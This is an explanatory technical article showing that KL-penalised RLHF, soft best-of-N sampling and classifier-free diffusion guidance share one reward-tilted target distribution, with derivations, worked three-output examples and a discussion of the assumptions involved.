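# RLHF, test-time scaling and diffusion guidance as ways of sampling from one reward-tilted distribution

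## The three practices and the claim that connects them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), test-time scaling and diffusion guidance are three ways of getting better outputs from a generative model of text or images after its main training. RLHF adjusts the model's parameters so that it more often writes answers people prefer. Test-time scaling leaves the parameters unchanged and uses more computation on each question. Diffusion guidance steers an image generator more strongly toward the prompt while the image is forming. The methods developed largely separately, each with its own vocabulary. In *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) argued that all three aim to sample from the original model's outputs after reweighting them to favour those with high ratings.

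### How the models generate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. For an output x made of the tokens w₁ to w_T, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

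π_ref(x) = π_ref(w₁) × π_ref(w₂ | w₁) × … × π_ref(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here π_ref is the reference model, the model before any adjustment. The formula leaves out the prompt because it stays fixed. If the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.8 after some question, and then gives a full stop 0.5, the two-token answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Anyone with access to the model can compute the probability of any finished text this way. Drawing only texts with some property of the whole, such as a correct final answer, is much harder, because the program picks each token before the later ones exist.

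A diffusion model refines a whole image at once, starting from noise. Its training runs the process in the other direction. The developer takes a clean image x₀, picks a noise level σ_t between 0 and 1, and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √(1 − σ_t²) · x₀ + σ_t · ε

The picture is almost intact when σ_t is near 0 and almost entirely noise when σ_t is near 1. A neural network takes the noisy picture and the noise level and predicts the noise ε, and it is trained to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it.

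The best possible guess at the noise, negated and divided by σ_t, equals the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The score gives the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its density fastest. Generation therefore follows learned directions toward more probable images, but its goal is to sample from the distribution rather than find the most probable image. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, a set of summer-school lecture notes, gives the example of a distribution with half its mass around each of two separate peaks. An optimiser may correctly return one peak, but a sampler has to visit both equally often. All the statements below about a shared target concern sampling in this sense.

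A diffusion model supplies samples and scores but, as Jiao and colleagues point out, no explicit probability for a finished image. Quantities that simple arithmetic gives for a language model therefore have to be approximated for a diffusion model.

### Rewards from comparisons, and a measure of drift

A reward is a number r(x) that rates a finished output. A program can rate the answer to a sum by checking it, but nobody can write down a rule for rating a summary or a poem, so developers estimate the reward from people's choices between outputs. Choices work better than grades for this purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, reported that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained grades, and that comparisons were almost as useful as grades in synthetic tests.

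The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden reward and that a person picks output a over output b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. To fit a reward model, developers typically take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

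RLHF also needs a measure of how far a model has drifted from its starting point. The standard one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of each output's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and infinite if P can produce an output that Q cannot. The order of P and Q matters. With natural logarithms, the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37.

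### What the practices involve

Lambert describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons they have collected, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. In the last step, the language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers update the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They commonly subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model, because without it the model can drift into text that the reward model rates highly but people do not. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one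 of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

"Test-time scaling" covers two activities that share little beyond the extra computation. Parallel scaling draws many independent answers to the same question, then selects or combines them. Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, while majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. Sequential scaling lets a single answer run longer, so that later reasoning can build on earlier reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way to do this, called budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, the program suppresses the end marker and can append the word "Wait". In the experiments, the program did this up to six times in a row, and performance rose with the added reasoning, though extrapolation worked only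 "to some extent".

It is not yet clear whether parallel or sequential sampling makes better use of computation. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues against parallel sampling because, once the easy problems are solved, each further solution often takes exponentially more computation. But *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that longer chains of reasoning often lower accuracy, and concludes that no strategy is best in all cases. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), practitioners still cannot tell from earlier comparisons which approach to choose for a given kind of task.

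The claim of a shared target applies only to parallel test-time scaling that selects answers by a reward. It doesn't cover majority voting, which attaches no fixed reward to an individual answer, or appending "Wait", which changes what the model produces without reweighting anything. The claim is therefore narrower than its wording suggests, especially since Lambert notes that as of 2026 selection by a trained scoring model had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models.

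The most familiar form of diffusion guidance is classifier-free guidance (CFG). The image model learns two scores, one that uses the prompt and one that ignores it. At every denoising step, the program computes both, multiplies their difference by a guidance weight γ, and adds the result to the score that ignores the prompt. Setting γ = 1 gives plain conditional sampling. Users often set γ higher because exaggerating the difference tends to make the image fit the prompt better, though, as Lu notes, it also moves farther from the base distribution. Classifier guidance instead gets the difference from a separate classifier that works on noisy images.

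### The claim

The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible output x by exp(r(x)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. It favours outputs with high reward, more strongly when β is small, and gives zero probability to any output the reference model could not produce.

The short note by Jiao and colleagues, released on 21 September 2025, is entirely mathematical. Its central claim is about soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one as ordinary best-of-N does. As N goes to infinity, the distribution of the returned output approaches the tilted distribution, which is also the "optimal unconstrained distribution obtained in RLHF" if both methods use the same β. In that limit, users would see the same distribution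 of answers whether a developer trained the model or left it untouched and drew more samples.

The claim about images has the same form. Suppose we draw N images from the conditional model for a prompt c and return one with probability proportional to p(c | x)^w, where p(c | x) is the probability an ideal classifier would assign to the prompt given image x, and w is a positive number. As N grows, the distribution of the returned image approaches the sharpened distribution that CFG is meant to produce at γ = 1 + w. In the terms used for text, the reward is log p(c | x) and β is 1/w. Soft best-of-N is therefore equivalent to the goal of CFG, which is a weaker claim than equivalence to CFG as people run it.

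The note also covers reinforcement learning from internal feedback, which uses the model's own confidence as the reward. Matching this practice to the other three requires the much stronger assumption that the reference model already reproduces the distribution of human preferences.

The part about RLHF predates the 2025 note by Jiao and colleagues, who credit the earlier work. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the tilted distribution as the optimum under a limit on KL divergence. To estimate the expected reward under that optimum, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β). This is essentially the calculation behind soft best-of-N, but they used it as a benchmark for reinforcement learning and did not propose it as a substitute. The 2025 note, subtitled "An anthology", mostly collects such facts.

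By 2026, teaching materials covered the shared target. Lu's notes, from a summer school that ended on 2 July, treat guidance, reward tilting and reinforcement learning at inference time in one chapter and refer to their "common mathematical language". In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a 2026 course, Lambert presents RLHF with its penalty as movement toward a "reward-tilted reference", and credits the name to an AI in the slides. Research on image models uses the same idea. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies the tilted distribution with the optimal policy behind RLHF, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) builds its method on the score of that distribution. There is little dispute about the target, but whether the methods reach it depends on four premises.

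### What the claim assumes

Jiao and colleagues assume outright that the learned reward is the true one, but the data behind real reward models are noisy. In the 2019 OpenAI paper, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Bradley-Terry allows for noisy choices, so disagreement alone does not contradict it. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, another lecture in the 2026 course, lists more serious problems: preferences can drift during labelling, depend on framing and, at high complexity, form cycles in which a is preferred to b, b to c and c to a. No reward that gives each option a single number can reproduce such a cycle. A wrong reward makes the target less desirable, but it does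 not by itself break the equivalence, because RLHF and soft best-of-N still have the same target if they use the same faulty reward.

The claim assumes that training reaches the unconstrained optimum, the best of all possible distributions over outputs. Real training can reach only what the network can represent and the optimiser can find. Ziegler and colleagues tested this in an experiment with a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and a model of 124 million parameters. After training on two million continuations, they found a "significant gap from optimality", which more training largely closed. That is encouraging, though the model was small and the continuations were only 24 tokens long. The tilted distribution is also the optimum only when training includes the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, omit the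 penalty, so their training has no penalty coefficient β to match.

**The number of samples is unlimited and rewards are bounded.** The theorem describes the limit of infinite N, and the N needed to come close can grow exponentially with the largest reward divided by β. In the 2019 experiment, the trained models kept earning higher reward at larger KL divergences, but it was no longer feasible to estimate the optimum there by sampling. The theorem also requires every reward to lie between zero and some finite maximum, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not impose. Without a maximum, a very rare output could carry a large share of the weight and still be missing from any sample of practical size.

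Jiao and colleagues themselves report, citing earlier work, that standard classifier-free guidance (CFG) does not sample from the distribution it is meant to target. Lu also finds this, and shows that CFG's distribution matches the target only at γ = 1, where CFG reduces to ordinary conditional sampling.

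## The reward-tilted distribution

Whether a method reaches the shared target depends on exactly what that target is. For a reference model π_ref, a reward r and a temperature β above zero, the reward-tilted distribution is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The sum runs over all possible outputs x; for images, an integral replaces it. The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. Z must be finite, which is guaranteed if rewards have an upper limit. The later section on wrong rewards covers the case where Z is infinite.

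The reward can also be the reference model's own log-probability. The tilted distribution is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β and normalized. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) examines distributions of this kind.

The reward and β affect π* only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a setting such as β = 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the reward's scale. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model determine rewards only up to such a constant, so this ambiguity doesn't affect π*.

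The construction is older than language models. *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (Mandal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in option pricing and rare-event simulation, where tilting makes an unlikely event common enough to study. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the version with a KL penalty to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007.

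### Why the tilt is the optimum

RLHF with a penalty looks for a distribution q over outputs that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref)

Here E_q[r] is the average reward of outputs drawn from q. The Gibbs variational principle states that π* maximises J and that no other distribution does. To prove it, expand the KL divergence of q from π*:

KL(q ‖ π*) = Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) · Z / (π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ]
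= KL(q ‖ π_ref) − E_q[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π*. So the maximum of J is β log Z, and only π* attains it. The argument does not require x to be text, and Mandal and colleagues state the result for general probability distributions with a finite Z.

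The last line also shows that any other distribution q falls short of the maximum J by exactly β KL(q ‖ π*). *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses this shortfall as its measure of error. The shortfall matters in practice because a real network may be unable to represent π*. Dymetman points out that, among the distributions a network can represent, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(q ‖ π*). Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same problem as approximating π*.

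The result also means that π* has the smallest divergence from the reference model of any policy whose average reward is at least as high. A policy with that much reward and a smaller divergence would have a higher J than π*, which is impossible because π* maximizes J.

### An example with three outputs

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates its results with a model that has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The output with the highest reward is the rarest, and the average reward under the reference model is only 0.086.

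At β = 0.25 the factors exp(r/β) are 1.066 for A, 1.927 for B and 26.58 for C. Multiplying each by its reference probability gives 0.800, 0.385 and 1.329, which add up to Z = 2.514. Dividing by Z gives tilted probabilities of 0.318, 0.153 and 0.529. The average reward rises to 0.464. The KL divergence from the reference model is E[r]/β − log Z = 1.855 − 0.922 = 0.933.

These figures give J ≈ 0.230, which matches β log Z. The unchanged model has J = 0.086. Always returning C, the best answer, earns the full reward of 0.820. But its KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.00, so at this temperature its J is 0.071, slightly below the unchanged model's.

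The table shows the same model at other temperatures.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.212 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.933 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 2.910 |

As β grows, r/β shrinks toward zero for every output, all the factors approach 1, and π* approaches the reference distribution. As β falls toward zero, the factor for the highest reward outgrows the rest, and nearly all the probability moves to C. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the limit is the reference distribution restricted to those outputs, in their original proportions. No such limit exists if no output has the highest reward, as would happen if longer texts always scored slightly higher.

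### What a tilt can and cannot change

The constant Z cancels when one tilted probability is divided by another, which leaves a simple rule for the odds between two outputs x and y:

π*(x) / π*(y) = [π_ref(x) / π_ref(y)] · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

A reward gap of Δ therefore multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β). In the example, the reference odds of C against A are 1 to 15. At β = 0.25, the reward gap of 0.804 multiplies these odds by about 25, so C becomes 1.66 times as likely as A.

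By the same rule, one output overtakes another at the temperature equal to the reward gap divided by the log of the reference odds. C overtakes A at β = 0.297 and B overtakes A at β = 0.112. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues checked this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), using a simulation with two good answers. One had reward 0.75, and the other had reward 1.0 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

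Because the effect is exponential, small differences in reward can produce very large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two otherwise equally likely answers makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A model that loses its variety under such settings may have been trained correctly, since the target distribution itself has almost no variety.

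**Equal rewards** preserve the reference model's odds between answers at every β. Correct answers usually have equal rewards in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. If the reference model gives a standard solution 15 times as often as an unusual one, and both are correct, the target keeps the ratio at 15. Lowering β makes both more common relative to wrong answers, but to change the ratio between them, a developer has to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each rarer good answer by β times the log of how many times less likely it is than the most common good answer under the reference model, which gives all the good answers equal probability. They report better quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.

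An output with zero probability under the reference distribution keeps zero probability after tilting, because zero times any finite factor is zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, because their final softmax gives every token some positive probability. In practice, though, a tiny probability is nearly as hard to overcome. For an answer with probability 10⁻⁶⁰ to become as likely as a common one, its reward would have to be higher by about 138β.

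Conversely, a finite penalty never removes an output entirely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a safeguard, concluding that a generator with a KL penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is mathematically correct for the optimum, but it offers little reassurance, because an answer with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

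The same property is a problem for the developer when outputs are harmful. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points below every other answer. At β = 1 the tilted model still gives it about once in 74,000 attempts, so a person who keeps asking will probably get it. At β = 0.25 the rate falls to one in 30 million, but a service that handled a billion such requests would still produce the answer about 30 times.

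This assumes that the reward model gives the dangerous answer a lower score. If it gives that answer the same score as the others, the probability stays at one in 10,000. If it mistakenly scores it 1 point higher and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 22,000 and the dangerous answer becomes the most common one, with a probability of about 69%. Such mistakes are likely on rare outputs, since people seldom see them when comparing samples. Excluding an output altogether requires a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to a filter.

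### How the target differs from the best output and from conditioning

A system that maximised reward with no penalty would always return C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward alone unavoidably leads to a degenerate distribution for language models. They instead treat the tilt as a Bayesian update of a prior, the reference model. The tilted distribution still gives A and B some probability, and its most probable output, which at β = 1 is still A, need not have the highest reward.

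Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, draw the same distinction for image generators and robots. For robots, the reference distribution consists of recorded actions, and the reward is an estimate of how well things will go after each action. They warn that methods which only maximise reward often over-optimise it, which reduces quality and diversity. Sampling from the tilted distribution lessens this problem by keeping samples close to the reference distribution, though the figures above show that this constraint is weak when β is very small.

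The two aims also differ in how much data they need. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh consider a learner that does not know the reward, tries one output per round and sees a noisy score for it. The total loss over T rounds typically grows like √T when the aim is to pick the best output, but only like log T when the aim is to match π* at a fixed temperature. A small error in the estimated reward shifts the tilted probabilities only slightly, adding a loss proportional to the squared error, but it can completely change which output ranks best. The advantage of matching π* shrinks as β falls, because the logarithmic bound contains a factor of 1/β.

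Conditioning on an event is a special case of the tilt. It discards the outputs for which the event is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers a reward of 0 and wrong ones minus infinity. The factor exp(r/β) is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, whatever β is, so the tilted distribution is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer.

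With the more common rewards of 1 and 0, the tilt approaches this result only as β falls. In Dymetman's example, three valid outputs have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid ones have probability 0.25 each. Conditioning on validity raises the valid outputs to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The tilt at β = 0.25 raises them to 0.196, 0.432 and 0.354, and leaves 0.009 on each invalid output. The KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the tilted one is only 0.018, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the tilted distribution can still produce outputs that the conditioned one excludes. Dymetman notes that the usual RLHF objective therefore cannot use the conditioned distribution directly as its target.

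Conditioning on a prompt c also fits the formula. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of images given c is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x), which is a tilt with reward log p(c | x) and β = 1. Other temperatures do not give this conditional distribution. At β = 1/2, for example, the factor is p(c | x)², as if two independent labellers had both chosen c for the image.

Conversely, any tilt with bounded rewards can be written as conditioning on an invented event. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) uses a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the three-output example at β = 0.25, this could mean keeping every C, 7.3% of the Bs and 4.0% of the As. About 9.5% of all draws survive, and they follow π* exactly. This construction is useful for deriving algorithms, but the event has no meaning beyond the reward and temperature that define it, so it does not follow that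 a tilted model produces what the reference model would have produced given that the answer is good.

### The tilt one step at a time

The definition applies to finished outputs, but a language model has to choose a token, and a diffusion model has to remove some noise, long before there is anything to score. What they need at that point is the soft value of the unfinished output s:

V(s) = β · log E[ exp(r(x)/β) | s ]

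The average is over all the completions of s that the reference model might produce. For a finished output, the soft value is the reward. Before the first token, it is β log Z, which is also the maximum of J.

The exact rule for the next step follows from adding up probabilities. Under π*, the total probability of all outputs that begin with s is π_ref(s) · exp(V(s)/β) / Z. Dividing the total for s followed by token w by the total for s gives

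π*(w | s) = π_ref(w | s) · exp( (V(s, w) − V(s)) / β )

The reference model's probability for each token is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the token raises or lowers the soft value. This reweighting is a Doob transform. When the factors for all the tokens are multiplied together, the intermediate soft values cancel and leave exp(r(x)/β)/Z, so sampling token by token gives the reward-tilted distribution. Cohen and colleagues give a full proof for language models.

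Suppose that A and C from the example begin with the same token, u, and B begins with another token, v. The reference model chooses u with probability 0.80, and after u it continues to A with probability 15/16. At β = 0.25, the soft value is 0.245 after u and 0.164 after v, compared with 0.230 at the start. The rule therefore raises the probability of u to 0.847 and lowers that of v to 0.153. At the second step, it raises the probability of C after u from 0.063 to 0.624. The probability of C is then 0.847 × 0.624 = 0.529, as before.

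The average reward is lower after u (0.066) than after v (0.164), because most continuations of u lead to A. The soft value is still higher after u, because it gives extra weight to the small chance of a very good ending. The two measures agree only when the tilt is weak, which happens when β is large. Lu shows that the exact correction then reduces to one based on the average reward.

The correction for a token generally depends on all the text before it. Cohen and colleagues tested a method that ignores this dependence and adds the same fixed set of adjustments to the model's token scores at every step. This method reproduces π* exactly only if the same pattern of corrections is right after every possible beginning. It still improved accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tests, so part of the ideal correction seems to be the same at every step.

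An exact next-token rule always exists, so a model generating one token at a time could in principle sample from π* without any search. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved the general result, a one-to-one correspondence between scores for whole sequences and next-token rules. The difficulty is that the rule has to contain the soft values, and therefore information about the future.

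To force a model to produce text in a required format, programs often block any token that would make a valid ending impossible and rescale the remaining probabilities. This shortcut can distort the distribution because it ignores how likely each remaining token is to lead to a valid ending. Suppose that only B and C are valid. True conditioning preserves their reference odds, which gives B 80% and C 20%. Blocking tokens gives B 20% and C 80%, because both u and v can still lead to a valid ending, so the model chooses u 80% of the time and is then forced into C. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the correct rule, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance of reaching a valid ending after the token and divides it by the chance before the token. This is the Doob transform again, with a yes/no event in place of the reward.

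For diffusion models, the unfinished output is a noisy image x_t, and the soft value V(x_t) averages over the clean images that could emerge from it. Lu proves that the same rule holds for denoising steps. The tilted model's probability of moving from one noisy image to a slightly cleaner one is the reference probability times exp(ΔV/β), where ΔV is the change in soft value. The tilted model's score is the reference score plus the gradient of V(x_t)/β. *D-DOIT* (2026) proves the corresponding result for discrete diffusion models, which work on tokens or other separate symbols.

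A language model begins from a fixed prompt, but an image diffusion model begins from random noise, and *DPRM* (2026) notes that the tilt generally changes the distribution of a random start as well. If the noise carries almost no information about the final image, this change is negligible. But some samplers add no randomness after the start, so the initial noise determines the whole image. These samplers have nothing to reweight at later steps, so the entire tilt has to come from changing the distribution of the initial noise.

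All of this is exact, but almost none of it can be computed in practice. The soft value is an average over all remaining completions, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a 24-token text has about 6 × 10¹¹² possible versions. Sampling some of the completions can give a poor estimate, because rare ones often dominate the average. In the example, only one completion in 16 after u leads to C, but C accounts for 62% of the average of exp(r/β). Ten sampled completions miss C more than half the time. When they do, the estimated soft value of u is 0.016 instead of 0.245, which makes v look like the better choice.

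Diffusion models have the same problem. Lu also rewrites the soft value as the solution of a differential equation, but notes that solving the equation is no easier than computing the average. According to *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, existing approximations typically need compute-heavy gradient calculations or trial completions. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) points out that approximate values at successive steps may also be inconsistent with one another. When they are, the intermediate terms no longer cancel, and the finished outputs do not follow π* even if every step satisfies the rule.

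RLHF, best-of-N and guidance face this obstacle at different points. RLHF has to build the effect of the soft values into the network's parameters. Guidance needs the gradient of the soft values at every noise level. Best-of-N scores only finished outputs, for which the soft value is just the reward, but it has to generate many complete outputs and discard all but one.

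## Training a model toward the tilted distribution

Because J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*), RLHF reduces the model's KL divergence from the tilted distribution whenever it raises the penalised reward. The training program never computes that divergence, which would require Z. It samples an answer x from the current model π and gives it the adjusted reward

r(x) − β · log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

J is the average of this quantity over the model's own samples. The second term lowers the reward of answers that the model gives more often than the reference model does. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, the adjusted rewards start at 0.016 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.820 for C, so training favours C. At the tilted distribution, C has become more common and A and B rarer, which makes all three adjusted rewards equal to 0.230, so no small shift of probability can raise J.

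### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. The evidence is a "yes" from an invented yes/no variable like the one described earlier, and the probability of a "yes" is proportional to exp(r/β).

When statisticians cannot sample from a posterior directly, they can use variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the member q with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior). RLHF is such a search over the distributions the network can represent. Statisticians call J/β an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log Z. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, a model that always returns C has a KL divergence of 0.637 from the target, so its J is 0.25 × 0.637 = 0.159 below the maximum.

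This reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, so a bad result can come from either step. It also places RLHF beside sampling, the other standard way to approximate the target. Korbak and colleagues classed filtering and other decoding-time methods as sampling, and so sketched the link between RLHF and test-time methods three years before the note by Jiao and colleagues.

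They go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term, not reward maximisation. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without the term, and that a method that minimises a KL divergence without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. The second claim has held up better than the first, since several recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL term and still produce useful models.

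In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way to condition a model that predicts text, but they are unsure whether this is the best way to understand RLHF.

Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account did not explain why, in 2022 experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution may explain this. If the rewards of the reference model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This would account for the experimental pattern if the model moves through tilted distributions with smaller and smaller β as it trains, as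 it does in an idealised version of training.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF fits a reward model and then trains the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages by solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(x) = β · log [π*(x) / π_ref(x)] + β log Z

Z is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Substituting the formula into that model cancels Z:

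P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = β · log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β · log [π(b)/π_ref(b)]

DPO adjusts π until these probabilities best fit people's recorded choices. The language model serves as its own reward model. In the example, the log ratio under the tilted distribution is 2.36 for C and −0.86 for A. Multiplying the difference by 0.25 gives 0.804, the reward gap between C and A.

With enough consistent comparisons of every kind of output, and a network flexible enough to fit them, DPO has the same solution as RLHF. But real data leave some outputs out, and nothing directly controls those outputs because DPO learns from recorded pairs rather than the model's own samples. Also, if people chose a over b every time, the fit keeps improving as D grows, so training pushes b toward zero probability, whatever β is. A separate reward model fitted to the same choices has the same tendency,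 but developers can cap its rewards before they train against it.

### Weighted maximum likelihood and the direction of the KL divergence

Jiao and colleagues propose what they call "RL-free alignment". A developer draws outputs from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the model by ordinary maximum likelihood to reproduce the weighted sample:

maximise E_ref[ exp(r(x)/β) · log π(x) ] / Z

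The weighted outputs stand in for samples from π*. Maximising their log-probability is the same as minimising KL(π* ‖ π), called the forward KL divergence. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). GX-Chen and colleagues observe that methods that train a model on its own high-scoring answers, such as STaR and RAFT, can be understood as approximately minimising the forward KL.

The proposal avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but the weights become very uneven. At β = 0.25 one sample of C counts as much as 25 samples of A, so in a batch of 1,000 about 50 outputs carry 53% of the weight. The problem is much worse with a wider range of outputs. It is commonly measured by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the effective size is 37% of the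 actual sample at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and about one nine-millionth at β = 0.25. Jiao and colleagues report no experiments, and their method looks practical mainly for weak tilts. The problem is smaller for RLHF because it samples from the current model, which produces good answers more often as training goes on. But RLHF also learns nothing about an answer it has never sampled.

If the network can represent π*, then π* minimises both divergences. Otherwise, the two can lead to very different models. The reverse divergence heavily penalises producing outputs that are very unlikely under the target, but the penalty for leaving out some good ones is relatively small. The forward divergence heavily penalises missing any outputs that are common under the target, even if covering them means producing many bad ones too.

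Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences over a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence earns reward 1 if its last token equals its first, and 0 otherwise. About 35% of the reference model's sequences earn reward 1. The trained model conditions each token only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the third. It can match them most reliably by repeating the same token throughout.

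Training with the usual KL penalty led the model to this strategy. The model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The conditioned reference model, which is the target's limit as β falls, puts about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences that are not repetitions. The model with the lowest forward divergence covered those six far better, but only 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than before training, so a developer who needs valid answers would be unlikely to prefer it.

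Large language models are much more flexible than this one. Dymetman notes that no model of the usual kind can exactly match the conditioned distribution for some simple checks on text, but it is unclear how large the gap is in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the familiar contrast between the divergences comes from very restricted families, and that a flexible model can approximate a target with several peaks by minimising either divergence.

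The target also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) with β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the optimum to β · π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.228, 0.074 and 0.698, compared with 0.318, 0.153 and 0.529 under the tilted distribution.

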